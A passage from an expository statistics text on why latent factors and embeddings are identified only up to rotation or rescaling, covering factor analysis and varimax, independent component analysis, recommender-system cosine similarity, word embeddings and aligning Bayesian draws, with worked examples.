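The new factors $R^\top f$ are again independent with variance 1, so $L$ and $LR$ fit any data equally well. A rotation of $q$ factors has $q(q-1)/2$ free angles, which means one angle for two factors and 45 for ten.

Take two verbal and two mathematical tests, and turn the axes by 45 degrees:

| Test | General ability | Verbal–mathematical contrast | Verbal ability | Mathematical ability |
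|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Arithmetic | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Algebra | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

Every test has variance 1, of which 0.35 is noise. With the first pair of factors, the correlation between the two verbal tests is $0.7^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.65$, and the correlation between a verbal and a mathematical test is $0.7^2 - 0.4^2 = 0.33$. With the second pair, they are $0.78^2 + 0.21^2 \approx 0.65$ and $2 \times 0.78 \times 0.21 \approx 0.33$.

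Suppose a pupil has a value of 1 for both general ability and the contrast. In the other description, her verbal ability is 1.41 and her mathematical ability is 0. Her expected arithmetic score is 0.3 above average in both descriptions. In the first, this comes from her general ability, and in the second, from her verbal ability, because arithmetic has a small verbal loading.

Four tests are too few to determine the noise variances of a two-factor model. *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras, 2022) gives a condition equivalent to $(p - q)^2 > p + q$, for $p$ tests and $q$ factors, under which the data almost always determine $\Psi$. Two factors satisfy it with five tests but not with four. The example avoids the problem by assuming that all the noise variances are equal, as probabilistic principal component analysis does. The correlations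 then imply a noise variance of 0.35, but the factors can still be rotated.

### One intelligence or several

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a general intelligence, $g$, contributes to performance on every mental test, along with an ability specific to that test. The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone wanted to isolate several distinct abilities. The table describes the four tests equally well with a general factor and with separate verbal and mathematical abilities, so the tests could support either view.

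Part of the dispute was empirical. If $g$ is the only factor that tests share, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings on it, which implies that

$$r_{12}\, r_{34} = r_{13}\, r_{24}.$$

In the example, the left side is $0.65^2 = 0.42$ and the right side is $0.33^2 = 0.11$, so one common factor is not enough. Thurstone (1934), in *The Vectors of Mind*, objected that Spearman's method handled only one common factor, and offered a method that allowed any number. But even if the tests require two factors, these aren't necessarily verbal and mathematical ability.

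The evidence for $g$ is that all the correlations are positive and that the general factor explains 75% of the variance the factors explain together. An argument against it is that which factor explains the most variance depends on the choice of tests. With ten verbal tests and two mathematical ones of the same kinds, that factor lies within 6 degrees of the verbal tests, so it is nearly the same as verbal ability.

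If the separate abilities are uncorrelated, vocabulary must depend slightly on mathematical ability to explain why verbal and mathematical scores correlate. To avoid this, Thurstone allowed the factors to correlate. In the example, each test can then load 0.81 on its own ability and 0 on the other, if the two abilities have a correlation of 0.51. Allowing correlated factors also enlarges the symmetry, because we can now replace $L$ with $LM$ and $f$ with $M^{-1}f$ for any invertible matrix $M$.

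Later hierarchical models explain the correlations between abilities by adding a general ability, $g$, above the specific ones. If verbal and mathematical ability depend equally on $g$, each test loads 0.57 on $g$ and 0.57 on the part of its own ability that is unrelated to $g$. These loadings give the same correlations of 0.65 and 0.33. The hierarchy includes both Spearman's and Thurstone's factors, but the four tests provide no evidence for it over the two-factor descriptions. With many abilities, however, a model with a single $g$ above them makes testable predictions about their correlations.

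Another critic, Godfrey Thomson, showed in 1916 that positive correlations like those Spearman reported could arise without any general ability, if each test drew on many small mental processes and the tests shared some of them. Tredoux (2025) describes the long argument that followed as rather one-sided, with most of the attacks coming from Thomson and his supporters. Other kinds of evidence could help decide such questions, such as a brain injury that impairs verbal skills but leaves mathematical ones intact.

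### Principal axes, simple structure and zeros

Principal component analysis chooses the first axis to explain as much variance as possible, and each later axis to explain as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying at right angles to the earlier ones. Applying this convention to the factor part of the example, $LL^\top$, gives general ability and the contrast. The convention doesn't determine the signs, and if two axes explain exactly the same amount of variance, it doesn't determine the rotation between them either.

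Ordinary principal component analysis has no separate noise term, so it would give loadings of 0.76 and 0.50 instead of 0.7 and 0.4. Rohe and Zeng (2023) explain in *Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference* that classical factor analysts preferred other ways to extract the factors because of this bias.

Thurstone's rule for choosing axes was simple structure, in which each test has as few non-zero loadings as possible. He found the rotations by hand and complained that the idea had met "a storm of protest from the statisticians". In 1958 Henry Kaiser turned a similar aim into a formula, varimax, which is now the most popular method. It looks for the rotation that maximises

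$$V = \sum_{j=1}^{q} \left[ \frac{1}{p}\sum_{r=1}^{p} \lambda_{rj}^4 - \left( \frac{1}{p}\sum_{r=1}^{p} \lambda_{rj}^2 \right)^{2} \right],$$

where $\lambda_{rj}$ is the loading of test $r$ on factor $j$. The bracket is the variance of the squared loadings on one factor, so it is large when some loadings are big and the rest are close to zero.

General ability has a squared loading of 0.49 on every test, and the contrast has 0.16 on every test, so $V$ is 0, its lowest possible value. For verbal and mathematical ability, the squared loadings are 0.605 and 0.045, which gives $V = 0.157$, the highest value any rotation can give. So a varimax solution with separate abilities isn't evidence against $g$, because a factor that affects all tests equally adds nothing to $V$.

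A third convention sets some loadings to zero. Bayesian analysts often require the first test to load only on factor 1, the second only on factors 1 and 2, and so on, with positive loadings on the diagonal of the loading matrix. With vocabulary first and arithmetic second, vocabulary loads 0.81 on factor 1 alone, and arithmetic loads 0.41 on factor 1 and 0.69 on factor 2. Factor 1 is then what the verbal tests share, and factor 2 is the part of mathematical ability unrelated to it. If arithmetic is listed first instead, factor 1 is what the mathematical tests share, and factor 2 is the part of verbal ability unrelated to that.

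Some orders of the variables do not work. If vocabulary and reading come first, the loading of reading on factor 2 is zero, so requiring it to be positive cannot determine the sign of that factor.

In the example, a single zero is enough to remove the rotation. Confirmatory factor analysis usually sets more loadings to zero, according to a theory of what each test measures, and data can refute these extra zeros. For example, a model with uncorrelated verbal and mathematical factors and no cross-loadings would predict a correlation of 0 between vocabulary and arithmetic instead of 0.33. *Efficiently resolving rotational ambiguity in Bayesian matrix sampling with matching* (Poworoznek, Ferrari and Dunson, 2021) cites earlier work in which zeros in different places led to solutions that were not rotations of one another.

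Giving the factors unequal variances does not by itself remove the rotation, although Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras suggest that it does. If the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the variances, replacing $L$ by $L D^{1/2} R D^{-1/2}$ for any rotation $R$ leaves the covariance $LDL^\top + \Psi$ unchanged. Unequal variances do remove the rotation if the columns of $L$ must also have length 1 and be at right angles to one another, as in principal component analysis.

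### Why non-Gaussian factors cannot rotate

The symmetry depends on the factors being normally distributed (Gaussian). Suppose two independent factors each take the value $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The people then lie at the four corners of a square. After a 45-degree rotation, their coordinates are $(\pm 1.41, 0)$ or $(0, \pm 1.41)$. The new factors are still uncorrelated and have variance 1, but they are no longer independent, because whenever one is non-zero the other is zero. Requiring the factors to be independent can therefore rule out the rotated axes.

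Independent component analysis uses this idea. Its linear version assumes that $x = As$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and the components $s$ are independent, with at most one of them Gaussian. It usually starts by transforming the data so that the measurements are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The only unknown left in $A$ is then a rotation or reflection.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a short proof that the data determine this rotation. With two components, it works as follows:

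1. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the logarithms of the densities of $s_1$ and $s_2$. Suppose that a rotation by an angle $\theta$ turns them into $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are also independent.
2. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$. Differentiating it once with respect to each variable gives zero.
3. The same logarithm is also $g_1(s_1) + g_2(s_2)$, with $s_1 = x_1\cos\theta + x_2\sin\theta$ and $s_2 = -x_1\sin\theta + x_2\cos\theta$. Differentiating this version gives

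$$\sin\theta\,\cos\theta\,\bigl[g_1''(s_1) - g_2''(s_2)\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for all } s_1 \text{ and } s_2.$$

4. Unless $\theta$ is a multiple of 90 degrees, the bracket must always be zero. Since $s_1$ and $s_2$ can vary separately, both second derivatives must equal the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, so both components are Gaussian.

If at least one component isn't Gaussian, the only rotations that remain are by multiples of 90 degrees, which only reorder the components or reverse their signs. For more components, the proof uses the fact that a symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues has unique eigenvectors, up to order and sign.

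The scale of each component is also undetermined, like the unit of the ability scale. The convention is to fix it by setting each component's variance to 1. Hyvärinen and colleagues regard the remaining ambiguities as rather trivial, and they usually are when the goal is to separate mixed signals.

By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so algorithms find the components by looking for the combinations of measurements that are furthest from Gaussian. Covariances are no help in this search because they are the same for every rotation. The basic version of the method assumes as many components as measurements and no noise. If there is noise, even an analyst who knows $A$ exactly can't recover each person's components exactly.

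In time series, differences in how the components fluctuate over time can also identify the axes, even without non-Gaussian distributions. If the mixing is nonlinear, however, non-Gaussian components are not enough to identify the axes. The same problem arises with variational autoencoders.

### When varimax recovers the original factors

Rohe and Zeng connect this argument with Thurstone's practice. They prove that principal component analysis followed by varimax recovers the original factors, up to order and sign, if the factors are independent and leptokurtic. Leptokurtic means that the kurtosis

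$$\kappa = \frac{E(X - \mu)^4}{\bigl(E(X - \mu)^2\bigr)^2}$$

is above 3, its value for a Gaussian. Such a distribution typically has many values near the centre and a few extreme ones. The factors that equal $\pm 1$ have a kurtosis of 1, and for them varimax picks the wrong axes. Applied to people's factor values, the criterion is 0 at the true axes and 2 at the axes rotated by 45 degrees. Independent component analysis can handle this case, so varimax needs a stronger assumption.

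Simple structure often meets that assumption. Rohe and Zeng show that a variable with a finite fourth moment is leptokurtic if it is zero with probability above 5/6 but not always zero. In a plot of one factor against another, sparse factors produce streaks of points that radiate from the centre, and varimax aligns the axes with these streaks. Thurstone used the same plots as a diagnostic. He wrote that a plot with points spread evenly inside a circle "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn".

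Rohe and Zeng applied the method to citations among 22,688 academic journals. With 10 factors, the words most typical of each factor's journal titles pointed to broad fields such as medicine, economics and geology. With 50 factors, probability and statistics shared one factor, and with 100 they were separate. The last few of the 100 factors looked noisier, but the streaks were still visible.

Their theorem applies to the loadings as well as to people's factor values, if the loadings behave like independent draws from a leptokurtic distribution. The covariance calculation still holds, so if people's factor values are Gaussian, $L$ and $LR$ give the data the same probability. The assumption about loadings selects the axes as a prior does, but an analyst with many tests can check it by looking for streaks.

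The method becomes unreliable as the factors approach a Gaussian distribution. In the discussion published with Rohe and Zeng's paper, Marianna Pensky simulated two factors without measurement noise. Increasing the number of rows from 100 to 500 reduced the average error from 0.17 to 0.08 when the factors had a kurtosis of 9, but only from 0.34 to 0.30 when the kurtosis was 3.25, close to the Gaussian value of 3. Han (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, pointed out that the number of factors often grows with the size of the data, and examined when varimax still works in that case or when the kurtosis approaches 3.

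Mental tests are a hard case for this method. Publishers often rescale scores to follow a bell curve. The theorem also assumes independent factors, but verbal and mathematical abilities may well correlate. In the example with correlated abilities, the verbal and mathematical tests point in directions about 60 degrees apart, so perpendicular axes can't pass through both groups. Varimax places each axis about 15 degrees from its group, which produces the small loadings of 0.21.

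### Aligning the draws of a Bayesian fit

In a Bayesian factor analysis, MCMC draws can move through all rotations of the loadings. If the prior is also unchanged by rotation, as it is with independent $N(0, 1)$ priors on the loadings, the posterior mean of every loading is zero, which would wrongly imply that the tests are uncorrelated. Averaging $LL^\top$ over the draws avoids this problem because rotation doesn't change $LL^\top$.

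Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras proposed the rotation-sign-permutation algorithm to make the loadings themselves comparable. It runs after the sampler has finished:

1. Apply varimax to each draw separately.
2. Average the rotated loadings over all draws to get a reference matrix.
3. For each draw, choose the order and signs of the columns that bring it closest to the reference, measured by the sum of squared differences.
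4. Recompute the reference from the reordered draws, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the total distance stops falling.

In one of their illustrations, a draw has loadings $(0.02, 0.00)$, $(-0.63, 0.55)$ and $(0.47, 0.71)$ for three variables. Varimax turns them into $(0.02, 0.01)$, $(-0.84, 0.06)$ and $(-0.05, 0.86)$, so each variable now has a large loading on at most one factor. Another draw may have the same pattern with its columns swapped or its signs reversed, so the later steps are needed. These steps closely follow the method Stephens used to relabel clusters.

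Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras tested the algorithm on nine mental tests taken by 145 pupils at a school in Chicago, from data first published in 1939. The posterior means after alignment were:

| Test | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual perception | −0.28 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Cubes | −0.16 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Lozenges | −0.28 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Paragraph comprehension | −0.89 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
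| Sentence completion | −0.84 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Word meaning | −0.84 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Speeded addition | −0.18 | 0.78 | −0.07 |
| Speeded counting of dots | −0.03 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Speeded sorting of straight and curved capitals | −0.26 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Factor 1 is verbal ability with its sign reversed, factor 2 is speed and factor 3 is visual ability. Sorting capital letters depends on both speed and visual ability, which makes sense for a quick task about shapes. If we reverse the sign of factor 1, nearly all the small loadings are positive. They reflect the positive correlations between the three groups of tests, the pattern that Spearman attributed to $g$.

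With four factors, the verbal loadings came out positive, and the joint 99% credible region, which covers all the loadings at once, included zero for every test on one of the factors. Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras took this as a sign that the factor was superfluous. In 150 simulated data sets, counting the remaining factors gave better estimates of the true number than an earlier method by Christian Aßmann and colleagues. That method, which rotates each draw freely towards a reference, was much faster but tended to find too many factors when the fitted model had many more than the true number.

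Step 3 of the rotation-sign-permutation algorithm takes the most computation. With $q$ factors there are $2^q\, q!$ combinations of signs and orders, about 3.7 billion for ten factors. For each of the $2^q$ sign patterns, the exact version solves an assignment problem to find the best order instead of trying every order, so ten factors require 1,024 such problems per draw. Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras consider this practical up to about ten factors. For larger models they use simulated annealing, a random search that accepts worse solutions less often as it proceeds.

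This exponential search is avoidable because, once a column of the draw is matched to a reference column, the better sign for that pair doesn't depend on the other columns. The algorithm could calculate the distance under both signs for each possible pair, keep the smaller one, and solve a single assignment problem per draw. This would give the same result as the exact version.

MatchAlign, from Poworoznek and colleagues, reduces the computation in a different way. It also begins with varimax, but uses one of the draws as a fixed reference. To get a typical draw, it picks the one whose loading matrix has the median ratio of largest to smallest singular value. It then takes the columns of each remaining draw, from longest to shortest, and matches each to the nearest unused reference column or its negative. An early match can force a poor one later, because the procedure does not change earlier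 matches.

MatchAlign was roughly 10 times faster than the quickest version of the earlier algorithm with 5 or 10 factors and 100 times faster with 25 or 50. To measure accuracy, Poworoznek and colleagues compared the average of $LL^\top$ over the draws with the matrix obtained from the average aligned loadings. In their eight simulated settings, MatchAlign's error ranged from slightly below that of the exact version to about 3.5 times as large. It was lower than the quickest version's error in seven settings and more than twice as high in the eighth, which had 100 variables and 5 sparse factors.

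MatchAlign was also tested on a model with 25 factors, fitted to measurements of 107 chemicals in 4,468 people from a US health survey. It aligned the draws in about 16 seconds. The error of the quickest earlier version was about 20 times higher. The exact version isn't practical with that many factors, so this example doesn't show how close MatchAlign came to the best possible alignment.

Narrow intervals after alignment are not evidence that the axes are real. In the four-test example, with plenty of data, the aligned loadings would cluster tightly around 0.78 and 0.21, even though axes for general ability and the contrast would fit equally well. The intervals measure only the uncertainty in the loadings given the varimax convention.

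Aligned draws also work poorly for choosing the number of factors by model evidence. As with mixture models, estimating the evidence requires draws that preserve the symmetry of the posterior, and Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras found that their estimates were more accurate with the raw draws.

Nothing needs to be aligned if the aim is to estimate correlations or predict missing scores. Schiavon, Canale and Dunson (2021), in *Generalized infinite factorization models*, deliberately leave the loadings unconstrained in a model of which bird species occur together. Their prior can use information about the species, such as size or diet, to determine which loadings to shrink towards zero. In the four-test example, a pupil who scores one standard deviation above average on vocabulary, reading and arithmetic has an expected algebra score 0.76 standard deviations above average, whether the factors are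 general ability and a contrast or two separate abilities.

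## Recommender systems: rescaling the learned features

A film service has ratings from many users, but each user has rated only a few films. Matrix factorization, a standard method for predicting the missing ratings, gives every user $u$ a vector $p_u$ and every film $i$ a vector $q_i$, each with $k$ numbers. The predicted rating is their dot product:

$$\hat r_{ui} = p_u^\top q_i = \sum_{f=1}^{k} p_{uf}\, q_{if}.$$

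*Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) illustrates the method with two axes, one from serious to escapist and the other from female-oriented to male-oriented. The model predicts a high rating when the user and the film lie far out in the same direction. Learned axes can also measure something vaguer, such as quirkiness, or have no recognisable meaning.

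Factor analysis requires the factors to be independent with variance 1, which leaves only rotations and reflections. Basic matrix factorization requires nothing of the kind from its users, so we can multiply every film vector by any invertible matrix $M$ and undo the change in the user vectors:

$$(M^{-\top} p_u)^\top (M q_i) = p_u^\top M^{-1} M q_i = p_u^\top q_i.$$

Scalings, sign flips, permutations and rotations are all special cases of $M$. With 50 features, $M$ has 2,500 free entries. If the full table of predictions has rank $k$, any two sets of vectors that produce it are related by some $M$, so the table determines the vectors only up to a choice of $M$. If the ratings are sparse, they may not determine the table either.

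### Identical predictions, different similarities

Services also use the film vectors to find similar films, usually by cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The table shows two films and two users, first with their original vectors and then with the film axes rescaled and the user vectors adjusted to compensate.

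| Film axes multiplied by | Films | Users | First user's ratings | Second user's ratings | Cosine between films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (3, 1), (3, −1) | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 0 |
| 2 and 0.5 | (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5) | (1.5, 2), (1.5, −2) | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 and 2 | (0.5, 2), (0.5, −2) | (6, 0.5), (6, −0.5) | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | −0.88 |

Depending on the rescaling, the films look unrelated, nearly alike or nearly opposite, and no rating could show which is correct. The cosine between the two users also changes, from 0.8 to −0.28 and 0.99. The plain dot product between films doesn't help, because it changes from 0 to 3.75 and −3.75. Only the dot product between a user and a film is invariant. Nishihara and colleagues had already warned in 2013 that distances between learned features can mislead for this reason.

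### How the training penalty chooses the scaling

Most recommender systems add a penalty on large parameters during training. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that the form of the penalty decides whether the cosines have unique values. Their data table $X$ has a row for each user and a column for each item. The model approximates $X$ by $XAB^\top$, where the rows of $B$ are the item vectors and the rows of $XA$ are the user vectors. They compare two common training objectives:

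$$\min_{A,B}\; \|X - XAB^\top\|^2 + \lambda \|AB^\top\|^2,$$

$$\min_{A,B}\; \|X - XAB^\top\|^2 + \lambda \left(\|XA\|^2 + \|B\|^2\right).$$

Here $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The product penalty in the first objective depends on $A$ and $B$ only through $AB^\top$, so it does not determine the scaling.

The second objective penalizes the user and item coordinates separately, which fixes the scale of each axis. Suppose that on one axis the squared user coordinates add up to $S$ and the squared item coordinates to $T$. Multiplying the user coordinates by $c$ and dividing the item coordinates by $c$ changes the penalty on that axis to $c^2 S + T/c^2$. This is smallest when the two terms are equal, so each axis has one best scaling. Rotating the features still leaves the objective unchanged, but it doesn't affect cosines.

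In the two-film example, the scaling that minimizes the separate penalties gives the films the vectors $(1.73, 1)$ and $(1.73, -1)$, whose cosine is 0.5. This cosine is unique, but it depends on who uses the service. If more users had strong preferences along the second axis, this scaling would stretch that axis for the films and lower their cosine. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique cosines are the best measure of similarity. They also cite earlier experiments in which the product penalty predicted held-out data more accurately, so an analyst who chooses the penalty for accuracy may get arbitrary cosines.

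The extreme case is a model with as many features as items. The solution with the product penalty is then

$$AB^\top = V \,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{1 + \lambda/\sigma_i^2}\right) V^\top,$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $X$ and $V$ is a square matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1. We can put the whole diagonal matrix into $A$, which leaves $B = V$. Every pair of different items then has cosine 0, so each item is similar only to itself. If we put the diagonal matrix into $B$ instead, different items generally have non-zero cosines, and the cosines between users are those of the raw data. This can happen because there are enough axes to give every item its own. With fewer axes than items, the items cannot all be perpendicular.

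Steck and colleagues also ran a simulation with fewer axes. They knew of no good measure of semantic similarity for real items, so they generated data with known groups. The data had 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and users chose items according to their taste for each cluster and the items' popularity. They fitted 50 features with each objective. They plotted the item cosines under three scalings, none of them extreme, for the product penalty, and the unique cosines for the separate penalties. The four plots look very different, but Steck and colleagues compared them only by eye and did not score how well each version recovered the clusters.

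### Does training on unit-length vectors help?

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts this result for models trained on dot products and agrees that normalising the vectors afterwards doesn't fix the problem. It proposes requiring every item vector to have length 1 during training. Rescaling the axes would then usually change the length of some item vector and break the requirement. Systems that match images with captions, or compare faces or sentences, often train on normalised vectors already.

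Bouhsine claims to prove that no rescaling other than the trivial one can keep all the lengths at 1. If rescaling multiplies coordinate $f$ by $m_f$, an item $b$ keeps its length only if

$$\sum_f (m_f^2 - 1)\, b_f^2 = 0.$$

According to the proof, $b_f$ must be zero wherever $m_f \neq 1$, but positive and negative terms can also cancel. For example, the items $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ are perpendicular. Multiplying the first coordinate by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and the second by $\sqrt{0.5}$ gives $(0.87, 0.5)$ and $(0.87, -0.5)$, which still have length 1 but now have a cosine of 0.5. The user vectors can be rescaled to compensate, as before, because Bouhsine's constraint applies only to the items.

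The result does hold if the items are varied enough. Let $G = M^\top M$. After the change, an item $b$ has squared length $b^\top G b$, which must equal 1, so each item gives one linear equation for the entries of $G$. A symmetric $k \times k$ matrix has $k(k+1)/2$ independent entries, so with that many independent equations the only solution is $G = I$. Then $M$ is a rotation or reflection, and no cosine can change. With two features, this takes three items whose equations are independent. Adding the item $(1, 0)$ to the example is enough, since the rescaling would give it length 1.22 instead of 1.

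With 50 features, requiring unit-length item vectors fixes all the cosines only if there are at least 1,275 suitable items. The simulation by Steck and colleagues had only 1,000 items, so the requirement could not have fixed all the cosines there, although 50 suitable items would be enough to rule out rescalings along a given set of axes. A large and varied catalogue can easily contain enough suitable items, and requiring unit-length user vectors too would add more equations.

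Requiring unit length can change the predictions, so it is not a pure convention like the gauges in the sequence models. If one film's vector is twice another's, every user's predicted rating for it is twice as high, and no $M$ can give both vectors length 1. The constraint therefore excludes some patterns of ratings that the original model allowed.

The lengths can also carry useful information. In *On the Role of Weight Decay in Collaborative Filtering*, Loveland, Ju and colleagues (2025) studied weight decay, which penalises the user and item vectors separately. With moderate weight decay, popular items ended up with longer vectors, even when the training loss depended only on angles. Most of this pattern disappeared without weight decay. On two of the four data sets, DirectAU, an angle-based method, did worse with too little weight decay than BPR, an older method based on dot products.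 Setting the initial vector lengths according to popularity let the researchers drop weight decay without losing accuracy. This is indirect evidence that a recommender may lose accuracy if it ignores length, though length may matter less for a system that only has to find similar items.

### Word embeddings

Word embeddings represent words as vectors, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context for other words. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) points out that the training objective depends only on products of word and context vectors. Multiplying the word vectors by any invertible matrix therefore leaves the objective unchanged if the context vectors are transformed to compensate.

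Researchers often judge embeddings by comparing cosines with people's ratings of how similar two words are. Rotations and uniform rescaling don't change cosines, but the other $d(d+1)/2 - 1$ independent directions of change do, where $d$ is the number of features. With the usual 300 features there are 45,149 of them. Carrington and colleagues tested pretrained vectors on two sets of human ratings. They also tested a version with uncorrelated coordinates of equal size ($VV^\top = I$, where the columns of $V$ are the word vectors), and one in which they searched for the rescaling of the 300 axes that gave the best score. The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings:

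| Vectors and test set | As trained | With $VV^\top = I$ | Best rescaling found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, WordSim-353 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.679 |
| word2vec, WordSim-353 | 0.700 | 0.645 | 0.797 |
| GloVe, SimLex-999 | 0.371 | 0.402 | 0.560 |
| word2vec, SimLex-999 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.583 |

The gap between GloVe and word2vec on WordSim-353 is 0.099 as trained and 0.004 with $VV^\top = I$, so nearly all of it could come from an arbitrary choice of coordinates. For the last column, Carrington and colleagues chose 300 numbers to fit the same few hundred word pairs they used for scoring, so those results don't show that the rescaled vectors are better. They recommend cross-validation for anyone who wants to use such a rescaling.

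They also rescaled the GloVe vectors at random 1,000 times. The original vectors scored near the top of the resulting range, so training does seem to find a better scaling than chance. A possible reason appears in Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Let $W$ hold the word vectors and $C$ the context vectors, and suppose that training minimises a function of $WC^\top$ by gradient descent in very small steps. If $D$ is the derivative of that function, then

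$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -DC, \quad \frac{dC}{dt} = -D^\top W, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{d}{dt}\left(W^\top W - C^\top C\right) = 0.$$

Training therefore preserves the initial imbalance between words and contexts. If both start from small random numbers, the imbalance is small, and the result is close to the scaling that separate penalties would select. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025), small steps approximately preserve the imbalance in linear networks, while steps large enough to make training oscillate drive it to zero.

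Some of the structure in word vectors doesn't depend on the scaling. Karkada and colleagues study why the vectors for the twelve months form a circle, and why a linear formula can recover the year from the vectors for historical years. An invertible matrix can turn the circle into an ellipse, but the months stay in the same order around it. A linear formula can still recover the year, with new coefficients, and an exact analogy such as "king minus man plus woman equals queen" still holds. If the analogy is only approximate, the word with the highest cosine to the left-hand side may change.

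In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) made the same kind of change to neural networks, multiplying the vectors that enter the final linear layer by an invertible matrix and changing that layer's weights to cancel the effect. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, all the predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between the vectors for different images changed by 0.13 on average. Each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.72. The Jaccard measure divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in at least one of the two lists, so about 8.4 of the ten neighbours were shared and 16% changed, although Cain gives the change as about 28%. The experiment shows that the predictions don't determine the neighbours, but it doesn't show that training by itself would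 produce such a distortion.

### Averaging draws and retraining models

A Bayesian version of word2vec usually gives all the vectors independent normal priors, which act like separate penalties and leave only rotations and reflections as symmetries. The posterior mean of every vector is then zero, as in Bayesian factor analysis. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by holding the context vectors of $K$ words constant, where $K$ is the number of features. The paper proves that this identifies all the other vectors if the $K$ vectors are linearly independent.

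In practice they take the constant values from a preliminary fit, and the choice of words then made no difference to their results. But different constant values would give different cosines with the same likelihood, so this convention alone doesn't make cosines meaningful.

It does make averaging possible. On MovieLens film ratings, with 85,000 observations, the posterior mean of the vectors had an average log-likelihood of −0.732 on held-out data, against −0.780 for the single best-fitting set. With 850,000 observations, the figures were −0.638 and −0.657.

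Rotations cause trouble in industry when a company retrains its model. Zielnicki and Hsiao (2025), in *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization*, describe the problem at Netflix. Suppose a second program learns from user vectors collected over three months, with 10 million users a day. It then has about 900 million vectors, and if the company retrains the recommender every day, all of them come from different coordinate systems. Recomputing them daily would be slow or costly, so Zielnicki and Hsiao convert the vectors instead:

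1. For each trained model, compute the singular value decomposition of the table of predicted scores, and divide the singular values equally between users and items. A shortcut makes this possible without building the full table.
2. Find the rotation or reflection that brings the item vectors closest to those of a reference model.
3. Apply the resulting changes to the users and items, which leaves every predicted score the same.

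They tested this on models trained two weeks apart. The average cosine between an item's old and new vectors was 0.04 before conversion and 0.82 after it. For users, it rose from 0.01 to 0.82. With models four weeks apart, the average after conversion was still 0.82 for items but only 0.75 for users, which fits their expectation that items are more stable than users. Most of the apparent change between models was therefore a change of coordinates. Step 1 also selects one scaling, so it can change the cosines between different items within a single model.

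### Similarities that don't depend on the coordinates

The constraint $VV^\top = I$ gives the same cosines whatever $M$ training produces, but those cosines may not be informative. In a model with as many features as items, the constraint makes every pair of items perpendicular, the result that Steck and colleagues found bizarre.

They suggest comparing items by their predicted ratings instead of their vectors. In the two-film example, the films' predicted ratings are $(4, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ for every choice of $M$, and the cosine between these lists is 0.8. A service with millions of users doesn't need the full lists, because the dot product between two of them is

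$$\sum_u \hat r_{ui}\,\hat r_{uj} = q_i^\top \Bigl(\sum_u p_u p_u^\top\Bigr) q_j,$$

and the matrix in brackets has only $k \times k$ entries.

An analyst still has to decide what similarity means. If we first subtract each film's average rating, the lists become $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and their cosine is −1. The cosine was 0.8 before because both films are fairly well liked, and it is −1 now because the user who likes one film more likes the other less. Both numbers are invariant, but they measure different things, and both depend on which users the lists include.

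Another option is to compute similarities directly from the record of who consumed what, without learning any vectors. Many such measures, including cosine similarity on the raw data, began as rules of thumb. Daniëls, De Pauw and Goethals (2026), in *Theoretically Sound Item Similarity Measures for Recommender Systems*, derive two new measures from probability models and show that the raw-data cosine is the solution to a specific optimisation problem. In their experiments, the results depended heavily on the choice of probability distribution, smoothing, and how the measure treated unknown entries. Unknown entries are ambiguous because a user who hasn't watched a film may dislike it or may never have heard of it.

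## Neural networks: reordering and rescaling hidden units

A neural network computes its output through hidden units, also called neurons. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. With one hidden layer of $h$ units, the output is

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{h} a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x + b_j).$$

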